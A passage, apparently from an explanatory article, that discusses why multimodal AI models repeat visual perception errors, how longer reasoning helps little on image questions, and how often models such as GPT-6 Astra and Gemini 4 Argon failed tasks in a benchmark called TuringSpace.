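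In Serval's counting experiment, by contrast, a reminder of the true count corrected the model within two steps. The reminder was text that the model could read accurately. A model can use a screenshot to correct an error only if it perceives the part that shows the error, and a model that misjudged an object's depth the first time may well misjudge it again.

The same difficulty would explain why longer reasoning helped much less with pictures on Humanity's First Exam. A chain of thought can use only what the model has extracted from the image. If the vectors that represent the image leave out the steam above a coffee mug, further reasoning can't recover it. That would be a loss of information, as the compression view requires, but from the input image rather than the training text. The failures could also arise later, if the vectors keep the detail but the model doesn't use it. Counting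 wrong answers can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could test whether a simple program can recover the detail from the vectors.

Stronger models misread less. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts in TuringSpace and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors made up 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures. These errors are repeatable, since a second attempt by the same model usually fails in the same way, but a model with better perception removes them.
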